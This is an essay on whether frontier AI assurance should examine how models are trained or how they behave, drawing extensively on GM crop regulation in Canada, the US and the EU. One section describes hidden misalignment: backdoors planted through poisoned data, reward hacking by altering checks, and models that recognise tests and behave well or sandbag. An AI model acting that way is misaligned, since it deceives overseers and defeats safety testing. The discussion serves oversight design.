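# Should AI assurance regulate how models are trained or how they behave?

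## What process-based and product-based assurance are

AI assurance is evidence and argument that an AI system is acceptably safe, checked by someone other than its developer. It is needed most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because people have the least experience of how they fail. An assessor of such a model sees only what the developer agrees to show and has limited time, so they have to decide whether to spend it examining how the developer trained the model or testing what the finished model does.

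At present most assessors test the model and take the company's word about the training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and regard the lowest as the peak of current practice. At that level an auditor typically has a few weeks, sometimes a few months, to query the model through a programming interface. The auditor also interviews key staff and reads written attestations about the training. At the second level, the work takes months and includes samples of the training logs, subsets of the training data and records of the company's computing use. Full access to the model's internals and training data comes only at the third level, which was not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper loosely estimates that an engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second.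 According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors whose access falls below a minimum threshold can offer only "limited" assurance, not "reasonable" assurance.

Process-based assurance concerns how a product is made, which for an AI model means the data, the rewards, the training runs and the developer's working practices. Product-based assurance concerns the properties of the finished product, however it was made. Both terms are used in the regulation of genetically modified crops, where governments have argued since the 1980s over whether a plant needs scrutiny because of the technique used to create it or because of its traits. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser present AI regulators with much the same choice of whether to regulate outcomes, process or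 both.

Some writers define assurance to include both process and outcome. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) borrows from accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and an assurance engagement also examines the processes behind them. The paper treats process and outcome as complementary signals, each incomplete. It acknowledges that its framework does not establish that a good process causes a good outcome, and relies on the widely accepted premise that it does. That premise may be safe enough for ordinary defects, but it needs separate evidence for the faults discussed below.

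### Trigger, evidence and requirement

The phrase "process or product" can refer to three different parts of a rule, and crop law shows the difference. In gene transfer, which produces the classic genetically modified organism, breeders insert DNA into a plant's genome, often from another species. In mutagenesis, they expose seeds to chemicals or radiation to alter the DNA at random, then keep the useful plants. Gene editing uses an enzyme such as CRISPR/Cas9 to cut the genome at a chosen place. The cell may then repair the cut with a small random error, or breeders may supply a template for a specific small change or for a longer stretch of foreign DNA. *Bottlenecks for genome-edited crops on the road from lab to farm* points out that many edited plants contain no foreign DNA. The simplest edits can be indistinguishable from the results of conventional breeding, according to *Rethinking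 gene-edited crop regulation*, which is why gene editing revived the old argument over process and product.

A trigger is the fact that brings a plant or a model under a rule. Use of gene transfer is a process-based trigger. Canada's trigger is product-based because its rules apply to plants with novel traits, however the breeder produced them. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* (Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues, 2019) compares ten jurisdictions and classes the triggers of eight as process-based and those of Canada and the United States as product-based, though experts dispute how to class the European Union. For AI, a compute threshold is a process-based trigger because the computing power spent on training is a fact about how the developer made the model. Brundage and colleagues prefer a product-based definition. They count a system as frontier if its performance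 on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, because they think capability bears more directly on risk than compute does.

Evidence is what the assessor examines once the rule applies, and it can concern the product or the process. For a genetically modified crop, the assessor may examine the nutrients and toxins in the harvested plant (product) or the breeder's account of what DNA was inserted and how (process). For an AI model, the assessor may examine safety test transcripts (product) or training logs (process).

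A rule's requirement is what it obliges the developer to do. The European Union requires labels on genetically modified food. These labels inform the buyer about the technique used to produce it, whereas a legal limit on a toxin in food concerns only the product. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an AI example of each. A process-based requirement in the EU's AI Act sets a standard for the statistical properties of the training data for certain AI tools. A product-based requirement would make an AI-assisted car brake pass the same test as any other brake.

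A regime can therefore be process-based in one respect and product-based in another. Most crop laws triggered by the technique still lead to an evaluation of the modified organism itself, and Eckerstorfer and colleagues found that the principles of risk assessment were very similar in all ten jurisdictions, whichever trigger applied. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* goes further and calls the distinction questionable, arguing that sound risk analysis considers both product and process, case by case, and that the choice mainly affects which plants are regulated at all. An AI law could likewise apply to models above a compute threshold and then require tests for dangerous capabilities. In the second-level audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, models are instead selected by capability, and the auditor then reads their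 training logs.

Much of the dispute over regulating crops has therefore been about what should trigger a review. With AI, the harder disagreement is about what evidence the review should consider. An argument that a technique is a poor reason to start a review does not show that the assessor should ignore the technique during it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network processes enormous quantities of text, predicting each fragment from the fragments before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragments more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text nobody would want continued.

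In fine-tuning, developers continue much the same procedure on a far smaller set of examples they choose, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a reward, a numerical score that may come from human raters, another model or a program that checks the answer. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

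The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power in the initial training still helps. An assessor examining the training process would therefore need the reward code and the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining text.

Developers choose the data and the reward, and the algorithm finds weights that score well, but no one writes an aim into the model at any stage. Many different sets of weights can score equally well for different reasons. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, mention networks that get the right answer by relying on something extraneous, such as a timestamp, that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. They add that models can absorb undesirable traits from their data without any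 instruction from an engineer, and that training can be so complex that a developer cannot build exactly the same model twice. The finished weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and whatever in them corresponds to an aim is spread across them, so even a developer who has all of them cannot look the aim up.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, describes a causal chain from training to behaviour. The design of the training determines what the network learns, and learning produces an internal structure. That structure gives the system its capabilities (what it could do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). These combine with the tools and access the system has in a given setting to produce its behaviour. An assessor can look for problems at any link, but the further the link is from behaviour, the more the assessor has to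 infer about what comes after it.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model has hidden misalignment if it tends to act against the developer's or user's intentions and ordinary testing does not reveal this tendency. It may be clear that the model can commit a harmful act but unclear when it would, so hidden misalignment is a matter of propensity. It can take at least three forms, which leave different traces.

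One example is a planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase or situation and behave normally otherwise. An insider could plant it, or an outsider could by slipping poisoned text into the training data. A tester who never happens on the trigger sees nothing wrong, but the poisoned examples are in the training data, so a complete and accurate record would contain the cause.

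Another is an aim that the model acquires by accident. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of checks. If the model can also earn the reward by altering the checks, training may strengthen that habit, which researchers call reward hacking. Nothing in the training data states this aim. A reader who knows what to look for may find the flaw in the reward code, but finding it doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit it.

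Strategic good behaviour under test is the form that poses the greatest problem for product-based assurance. A model whose aim conflicts with its developer's recognises an evaluation and behaves well until it ends, or deliberately performs below its ability. A wider range of tests improves the odds of finding a backdoor or an accidental bad habit, but may only produce more good behaviour from a model that recognises tests. The forms can also combine, since a model could acquire an aim by accident and then conceal it. Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance to become more likely as systems become more capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already lists the growing difficulty of reliable safety testing before release among the year's developments.

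### Behaviour, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts an auditor's evidence by the access it needs. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, which is enough for a behavioural test. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input). Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Behaviour and internals are properties of the finished model, so evidence about them is product-based. Most outside-the-box evidence is process-based.

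There is a reasonable case for starting with behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of the system's internals. The paper also holds that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true of a system that treats an auditor's query like any other, but a model that recognises tests does not. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that none does.

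Internal inspection partly avoids this difficulty because it does not depend only on the model's outputs. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access could keep comparing the answers given to conservative and liberal users indefinitely. An auditor with access to the activations could train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do so, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a model may represent a user's politics, or the fact that it is being tested, without acting on it, so a successful classifier is much weaker evidence of tailoring than a failed one is of its absence. As of 2024, researchers also could not yet thoroughly explain the computation inside a large model.

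Similarly, a plant science laboratory can sequence the genome of a finished plant, or measure its proteins and other molecules, without asking how the breeder made it. *Questions and Consequences of Omics in Genetically Engineered Crop Regulation* (Budnick, Butoto et al., 2025) describes a 2016 proposal by a committee of the US National Academies to screen new crop varieties in this way. A variety would need no further testing if it had no molecular differences from a plant already in use, or only differences that scientists understood and expected to be harmless. Varieties with potentially harmful differences, or ones that nobody could interpret, would need a full safety assessment.

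Budnick and colleagues write that, in many cases, changes in a DNA sequence do not give enough information to predict a risk. *Unintended Genomic Outcomes in Current and Next Generation GM Techniques*, a systematic review, found that the unintended DNA changes researchers reported varied with their method of analysis, and that most papers might underestimate them. How much can be learned from a complete DNA sequence, or from a complete set of model weights, depends on the methods used to analyze it.

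### Rules about technology, performance and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and classify regulatory requirements by the stage they target. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps at the acting stage. A performance-based rule sets a result the output must meet and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule targets planning by requiring the firm to identify its hazards, choose its own controls, and often also keep records and show that it followed the plan.

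In this scheme, product-based requirements on a model are performance-based, while process-based requirements can be either technology-based or management-based. A law that required developers to use particular reward functions would be technology-based. A law that required them to analyse how their rewards might go wrong, write down their precautions and let inspectors see the records would be management-based. Coglianese and Lazer note that other scholars call rules of this second type "process-based". The two types of process-based requirement are easy to confuse, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

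Coglianese and Lazer say that performance rules suit cases where government can easily measure the output, and technology rules suit industries whose firms work alike and whose methods stay stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum conclude that general-purpose AI is such a case, because regulators cannot foresee enough to prescribe designs, and performance standards need a way to test compliance that may not exist. Their argument relies heavily on the variety of AI's uses and harms. Variety is a weaker objection for hidden misalignment, which is a narrower target, and frontier developers train their models in broadly similar stages. Change is still an objection, because the methods inside those stages keep shifting. Measurement is also a problem, since a model that behaves differently under test is a clear example of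 an output that is hard to measure.

Food safety shows both the promise and the weakness of the management-based approach. American meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. Because inspecting the product missed the hazard, the US Department of Agriculture turned to the process. In 1996 it began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points at which they could control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. But a meat plant knows which bacteria it needs to control and what temperature kills them, whereas AI developers have no agreed reading in a training log that marks where a bad aim forms. Firms may also fail to do what they planned. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires firms to write a plan for using less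 of them but not to carry it out, so an assessor who saw only the plans would learn little about the firms' actual chemical use.

A developer's plan, a training log, a set of weights and a test transcript can each look reassuring for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Brundage and colleagues therefore list what an audit can and cannot detect at each level of assurance. An audit at the lowest level can detect dangerous capabilities that surface under standard tests, but not capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, undisclosed training runs or deliberate concealment by the company. An audit at the next level can expose results the company has cherry-picked, but it still misses problems in whatever the auditor did not sample. These lists mostly concern errors and deception by companies. When the model itself may be concealing something, an assessor also needs to know,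 for each piece of evidence, which faults the check could catch and which it would miss.

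## How Canada, the United States and the European Union regulate modified crops

Canada, the United States and the European Union have regulated modified crops for decades, and each uses a different trigger for review. Canada reviews plants with new traits, the United States reviews genetically engineered plants that have some connection with a plant pest, and the EU reviews plants made with particular techniques. Comparing the three is about as close to a natural experiment on the choice of trigger as is available. The United States and the EU have also tried to reform their rules. A US court overturned an American reform in 2024, and a European reform will apply from July 2028.

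### Canada

Canada's Seeds Regulations have no separate category for genetically engineered plants, but apply to novel traits. A trait is novel if someone intentionally selected, created or introduced it through a specific genetic change and it is not equivalent, in its use and safety, to anything already present in the same species grown in Canada. Breeders can produce a novel trait with gene transfer, mutagenesis or ordinary crossing. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* treats the Canadian system as the standard example of a product-based approach.

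The developer initially judges whether a plant is novel, and can ask the Canadian Food Inspection Agency if unsure. For a novel plant, the developer tells the agency where the plant came from and how it was modified, and submits evidence on whether it could become a weed, pass its genes to wild relatives, become a pest, or harm other organisms and biodiversity. The agency decides whether farmers may grow the plant and whether it may be used in animal feed, while Health Canada decides whether it may be used in human food. A review triggered by the product therefore includes some evidence about the process.

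Even in Canada, the technique used to modify a crop has some influence on whether the crop triggers regulation. Under guidance Health Canada issued in 2022, DNA from another species is one of the features that make a food novel. This criterion is formally product-based, because foreign DNA is a property of the finished plant, but in practice it mostly picks out plants made by gene transfer.

### The United States

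In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. Its central principle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), is that agencies regulate products by their characteristics and risks, not by the process used to develop them. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including any that a plant produces itself. The Food and Drug Administration oversees food and feed, and its consultations with developers of genetically engineered plants are voluntary.

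USDA had no law on genetic engineering, so it used its powers over plant pests, organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued the first rules in 1987, and their test for what to regulate is in force again today. APHIS regulates a genetically engineered organism if a plant pest supplied the DNA, received it or carried it in, or if the agency has reason to believe that the organism is itself a plant pest (USDA, Federal Register, 2026).

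This trigger covered most early genetically modified crops mainly because of how breeders made them, rather than their traits. Breeders usually delivered the new gene with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, or switched it on with a piece of DNA from a plant virus. A developer who avoided both could avoid the review. In 2011 APHIS concluded it had no authority over a Kentucky bluegrass that the lawn-care company Scotts had engineered to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, because Scotts had fired the genes into the cells on metal particles and used no plant-pest DNA. The product-based label that Eckerstorfer and colleagues give the American trigger therefore fits the 1986 principle better than it fits the APHIS rules, which apply only to genetically engineered organisms and depend largely on how the breeder engineered them.

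A developer who is unsure whether the rules apply can send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry. If they do apply, the developer needs a permit to move the plant or test it in a field, or can use a quicker notification if the plant meets set criteria. To sell the seed freely, the developer must petition for nonregulated status and meet what APHIS describes as the test for plant-pest risk, which is that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater risk than an accepted plant of the same kind. Once the plant meets that test, APHIS has no power to keep regulating it because of other concerns.

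In May 2020 APHIS replaced these rules with the SECURE rule. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes the change as a shift in focus from the method to the organism's properties. The rule exempted certain categories of plants that breeders could also have produced conventionally. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt and could ask for written confirmation. Other plants went through a new screening for plausible plant-pest risks, and only those that failed needed continued oversight.

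The last parts of the SECURE rule took effect in October 2021. On 2 December 2024, the federal district court for Northern California set the rule aside in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, holding that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies must make and justify their rules. The decision was about how APHIS handled this rule, so it is weak evidence about whether a product-based trigger is a good idea. It applied only to the future, and APHIS (2024) told developers the same week that permits and exemptions it had already issued remained valid. Some plants therefore remain exempt from a review that identical new plants might have to undergo.

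The rules from before 2020 are back in force, and APHIS is trying to change them again. In February 2026 its staff presented plans for an "efficiency rule". At present a developer needs a new petition for every transformation event (each separate insertion of a gene), even if the agency has already cleared the same gene in the same crop. Under the plan, one clearance would also cover later events. *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the White House budget office received an interim version of the rule on 8 June. The petition route was still in use on 9 November, when the agency announced a new petition, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

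The May notice in the Federal Register asked the public whether APHIS should make a more radical change and stop distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms, relying instead on its general rules for plant pests. The notice had drawn 1,153 comments by mid-June.

### The European Union

Directive 2001/18 covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Experts disagree about how to class the EU partly because this definition refers to both the altered material and the way of altering it. The directive's annexes list which techniques count and which do not, and they exempt mutagenesis. By 2001, plant breeders had used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations for decades, and lawmakers believed those methods had a long safety record.

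Gene editing was developed after the directive, which did not make clear whether it counted as exempt mutagenesis. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, took the question to court, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover methods of mutagenesis that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted. The ruling placed a plant with one edited letter of DNA under the same law as a plant carrying a bacterial gene.

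A developer who wants to market a plant under this law submits an environmental risk assessment, a plan for monitoring the plant after release, a method for detecting it and, for food or feed, a safety assessment. The European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion on food and feed applications. The Commission and the member states then decide whether to authorise the product, so the final decision is partly political. Authorised products carry labels and remain traceable through the supply chain, and a member state may still ban cultivation on its territory.

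The 2018 ruling was hard to enforce. The EU's network of official testing laboratories reported in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish an edited product from a conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence, so an inspector could not tell whether the law applied to an unlabelled sample. The Commission had already concluded in 2021 that the law was not fit for such plants, and it proposed a new one in July 2023.

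The European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation 2026/1388, the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, on 17 June 2026. It covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Plants containing genes from outside that breeding pool stay under the old law, as do microorganisms and animals. The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories.

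Category 1 plants are those that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. The regulation turns that idea into numerical limits:

- For targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of the DNA sequence, while a deletion may be of any length. No more than three such changes may fall within the coding sequence for any one protein.
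- For cisgenesis, the breeder may insert or substitute continuous sequences from the breeding pool, or invert or move continuous sequences of the plant's own DNA. The change must leave the plant's existing genes uninterrupted, unless the resulting combination of sequences already occurs in the breeding pool.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the genome. Bread wheat, with six copies, may therefore have three times as many as a crop with two.

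A plant that meets these limits is still excluded from category 1 if its intended traits include herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticidal substance. EUbusiness reports that Parliament requested these exclusions. The regulation's stated reasons are that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, and that insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. Patents do not affect a plant's category, but the developer must disclose any they know of.

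To get category 1 status for a plant, developers have to submit DNA sequence data, information on the technique, and evidence connecting the genetic changes with the intended traits. Under the American rule of 2020, they could declare a plant exempt themselves. National authorities handle requests made before a field trial, and the decision moves to EU level only if there are reasoned objections. Requests made just before marketing go directly to the EU. Once a plant has the status, the law on genetically modified organisms no longer applies to it or to its conventionally bred offspring. The seed carries a label, and a public database lists the plant and the technique used, but food made from the plant doesn't need to be labelled as genetically modified. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants.

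All other plants covered by the regulation fall into category 2. They still need authorisation, labels and traceability, but the amount of safety data required depends on the plant, and the authorities can waive monitoring after release where the evidence justifies it. Plants with traits such as better yield or drought tolerance can qualify for faster assessment, but herbicide-tolerant plants cannot.

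According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission still has to specify what information developers must submit. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), writing partly for the campaign group GMWatch, object in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* that the numerical limits are not adequate by themselves. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the excluded traits and the ban in organic farming among the reform's remaining limitations.

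To enter the EU's new system, a developer must have used one of two techniques and must document it. The criteria that separate the system's two categories are mostly about the plant's DNA, and the two exclusions are about its traits. EUbusiness is therefore only partly right to describe the reform as a shift towards regulating plants' genetics and not how breeders made them.

### One herbicide tolerance made in three ways

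Canola needs an enzyme called acetolactate synthase to make certain amino acids, and several common herbicides kill plants by blocking it. A small change in the enzyme can stop the herbicide from binding. A breeder can produce resistant canola by treating plants with a mutagenic chemical and keeping those that survive the herbicide, by adding a gene for a resistant enzyme from another species, or by editing one letter of canola's own gene for the enzyme. A farmer could spray all three crops the same way, and the chemically mutated and edited crops could have exactly the same altered gene.

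| Method | Canada | United States, under the restored rules | EU until July 2028 | EU from 17 July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis | Review, if the trait is new to Canadian canola | No APHIS review | Exempt from the law on modified organisms | Exempt |
| Gene transfer | The same review | APHIS review if a plant pest supplied or carried the DNA | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |
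| Gene editing | The same review | Usually no APHIS review if no plant pest was involved | Full authorisation | Category 2 authorisation |

In 1995 Canadian regulators assessed a herbicide-tolerant canola that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had made by chemical mutagenesis. They asked much the same questions about weediness and gene flow as they asked about canola made by gene transfer. The main concern with herbicide-tolerant crops is that the tolerance might spread to weeds or encourage farmers to spray too much. Neither effect depends on how the breeder altered the gene, so in this example the Canadian trigger fits the risk best.

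In the United States, APHIS decides whether to review the plant based on its connection with a plant pest. The review does not cover the main concern, increased herbicide spraying, because that is not a plant-pest risk. The Environmental Protection Agency can restrict the herbicide's use, but this regulates the chemical rather than the plant.

The EU's treatment of the edited canola is the oddest. The plant has one changed DNA letter, which is far within the limits for category 1, and it is in category 2 only because herbicide-tolerant plants are excluded from category 1. The regulation justifies this exclusion by the danger of resistant weeds, which it says arises "regardless of the breeding technique". But a canola with the same altered gene produced by mutagenesis is outside the regulation and does not need the authorisation required for category 2. Lawmakers added a sensible criterion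 based on the plant's traits to a law that applies only to plants made by certain techniques, so the criterion covers only some of the plants with the trait.

The example also shows that a regulatory trigger can depend on records. If the mutagenised and edited plants have the same DNA, laboratory tests cannot show which one needs authorisation, so the authorities have to rely on the developer's account of how each was made. In Canada, this uncertainty would not affect whether the plant needed a review.

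### The arguments for each trigger

Critics of process-based triggers object most to cases like these two canolas. Alan McHughen, a plant geneticist quoted in *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, complains that such triggers use up limited regulatory resources "without any consideration of actual risk". The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens argued in 2015 that new breeding techniques gave governments a chance to abandon process-based regulation. Giovanni Tagliabue, in *Product, not process!*, compares regulators with Procrustes, the robber of Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their feet to make them fit his bed. On this view, regulators keep trying to fit new techniques into an arbitrary category, when they should wait for the finished plant and then check whether it is safe.

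The EU's experience supports part of this criticism. A court had to settle whether gene editing fell under the 2001 directive, and the new law will not apply until ten years after that ruling. But a product-based trigger has unclear boundaries too. Eckerstorfer and colleagues found that no existing system identifies the plants it covers in a simple and unambiguous way. Courts or legislators have to decide which new techniques count under a technique-based trigger, while officials applying a trait-based trigger have to examine plants one at a time to decide whether they are novel. They conclude that neither kind of trigger is generally superior, and that a trigger's exact definition and the way officials apply it matter more.

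Another objection is political. The European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER), which is critical of genetically modified crops, argues that supporters of the new techniques want a "light-touch, product-based" status for them. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* replies that a product-based rule can be as strict as regulators want. Canada's rule supports this, since its trigger covers mutagenised plants that the EU exempts. But the American reform of 2020 gives ENSSER some reason for suspicion. It was also presented as focusing on the product, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight. People who want less regulation have often been the ones proposing product-based triggers.

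A better argument for process-based triggers is that they can catch changes nobody intended. Canada's definition of a novel trait refers to intentionally introduced characteristics, and the EU's two exclusions also refer to intended traits. Suppose a breeder makes a plant shorter and, without noticing, also raises the level of a natural toxin. If the shorter stem is not novel, the plant may never be assessed, because nobody knows about the toxin. A trigger based on the technique would send the plant for review anyway.

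That argument works only if the technique is a reasonable sign that something may have gone wrong. The EU's old law seems to have this backwards for mutagenesis and editing, because it exempts mutagenesis, which makes random changes throughout the genome, and covers editing, which targets a chosen place. The case for treating some other modifications separately is stronger. The new regulation keeps gene transfer under the old law because the foreign gene might carry risks of its own. It also keeps certain rearranged genes out of category 1, because the European Food Safety Authority found that they can involve new hazards. However, USDA reports in the Federal Register that decades of reviews have found no materially different risks in engineered plants. That finding covers only plant-pest risk and comes from a notice seeking ideas for deregulation.

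The three regimes' records cannot show which trigger for review works best. Nobody can count the harm avoided when a review stops a harmful plant or the prospect of review deters a company from developing one. Plants that never go through review may not be monitored in a way that would link them to any harm they cause. The regimes also differ in many ways besides their triggers. European politicians take part in authorisations, member states can ban cultivation, and shoppers see labels, whereas APHIS must clear a plant once it has ruled out plant-pest risk. If North American farmers grow more modified crops than European farmers do, any of these differences could be responsible.

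### What approval costs and who can pay

The costs of regulation are easier to observe than the harms it prevents. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large companies for CropLife International, the industry's trade association. Discovering, developing and gaining approval for a new genetically engineered trait cost an average of $136 million, of which about $35 million went on regulatory testing and registration. A survey published by AgbioInvestor in 2022 put the total at $115 million and the regulatory part at about $43 million. The regulatory share had risen from about a quarter to more than a third, and the whole process took an average of 16.5 years.

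These figures come from an industry with an interest in showing that regulation is expensive, and they combine the costs of several countries' regimes. A company that sells grain internationally needs approval wherever its customers are, so the 2011 survey counted traits approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five. If one country changed what triggers regulation, that would remove only part of the cost. The figures also don't separate out the testing a careful company would have done anyway.

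A multinational company can afford review costs of $35 million or more for a maize or soybean trait that it can sell across tens of millions of hectares. Most universities and small breeders cannot, and the money would be hard to recover on a minor vegetable at any price farmers would pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, reviews under the quicker screening that APHIS introduced in 2020 took about 41 days on average, and small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of the applicants. That is some evidence that the cost of review had been keeping smaller developers out, although gene editing was also becoming cheaper and easier in the same years.

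The EU wrote its new regulation partly with smaller developers in mind. National authorities handle requests made before field trials because smaller operators are likely to be involved at that stage, and small companies get extra help with category 2 applications. But edited herbicide-tolerant crops will still need full authorisation, so large companies will probably remain the main developers of that trait.

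Lighter review also shifts some burdens to other people. The National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade group, warned that the 2020 rule was not transparent enough and could disrupt exports, since a foreign buyer may require approval for a plant that the United States never reviewed. In Europe, organic farmers may not use category 1 plants and will have to keep them out of their supply, with seed labels and a public database to help. Under the regulation, accidental or technically unavoidable traces of these plants do not break the organic rules.

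## How well comparison testing has worked for modified crops

Once a modified crop is under review, regulators in most countries judge it largely by comparing it with a conventional crop that people already eat. They have done this for hundreds of plants since the 1990s, so there is a long record of what regulators can and can't detect with this kind of product-based evidence.

Regulators settled on comparison because ordinary toxicology works badly on whole foods. To test a pesticide, a laboratory feeds animals doses thousands of times higher than anything a person would swallow. Animals can't eat that much potato, and an animal that eats little else may fall ill from a poor diet whether or not the potato is modified. Many ordinary foods would also do badly in such tests. Codex Alimentarius, the food standards programme of two United Nations agencies, publishes guidance on modified crops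 that has been applied worldwide. Its *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003) notes that few foods have ever had a full risk assessment and that many contain substances that conventional testing would probably find harmful.

### Substantial equivalence

Regulators call the approach substantial equivalence. It dates from 1993, when experts from the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries prepared *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*. People have eaten most foods for generations without testing them, and the experts took that experience as the standard for new ones. One of their examples is a potato engineered to make a protein from the coat of a plant virus. Ordinary potatoes often catch the virus, so people have eaten the protein for a long time without harm. The engineered potato would count as substantially equivalent if it made a similar amount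 of the protein and if its natural toxins and main nutrients had not changed for the worse.

The OECD experts concluded that a substantially equivalent food "can be treated in the same manner with respect to safety" as the existing one. On that wording, a finding of equivalence ends the inquiry. The Codex guideline treats equivalence only as a starting point that helps the assessor find differences, and the assessor then has to work out whether each one matters. Critics and defenders of substantial equivalence often have different versions in mind.

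The Codex guideline also requires a good deal of evidence about the process. Developers must describe the organism that supplied the new gene, the method used to insert it, and where and how many times it went in. The guideline requires several kinds of evidence on the grounds that no single test can detect every unintended effect.

### How assessors make the comparison

The developer first chooses a comparator, an accepted plant to measure the new one against. Ideally the two are near-isogenic, meaning they share almost all their genes apart from the modification. The developer then grows both plants side by side in several places. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) describes the European Union's version, which requires at least eight sites and at least six conventional reference varieties in addition to the comparator.

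Trials need this many sites because soil and weather can affect a plant's chemistry more than its genes do. Chen and Kishino (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing of Inclusion of the Tolerance Interval*, cite maize trials in North and South America where the environment accounted for 72% of the variation in tryptophan, an amino acid, and genotype for only 7%. But for oleic acid, a fat, the environment accounted for 16% and genotype for 56%. A trial in a single field could make a harmless plant look unusual or hide a real change.

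After the harvest, a laboratory measures the substances on a standard list, which the OECD publishes for each major crop. The list for potatoes as human food has twelve entries, including protein, starch and vitamin C. Only one entry concerns toxins, the glycoalkaloids that potatoes make to deter pests.

If the plant makes a new protein, the assessor compares that protein with known toxins and allergens. Under the Codex guideline, the assessor should consider a possible allergic cross-reaction if more than 35% of the amino acids match an allergen's across a stretch of 80 or more. Anderson, Herman and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis-based food, feed, and environmental safety assessment of GM crops*, applied this test to a high-yielding maize made by their employer, the seed company Corteva. They searched a database of 2,081 allergen sequences and found no match above that threshold or run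 of eight identical amino acids. This kind of search can only find resemblances to known allergens.

Assessors then apply two statistical tests to the measurements. In a difference test, they assume that the new plant and its comparator have the same average level of a substance (μ₁ = μ₂) and check whether the data contradict this. In an equivalence test, they assume that the two averages differ by at least some margin *c* (|μ₁ − μ₂| ≥ *c*) and check whether the data rule that out. The margin is necessary because, as Chen and Kishino point out, nobody can prove that two averages are exactly equal. The EU sets it according to how much the reference varieties differ from one another.

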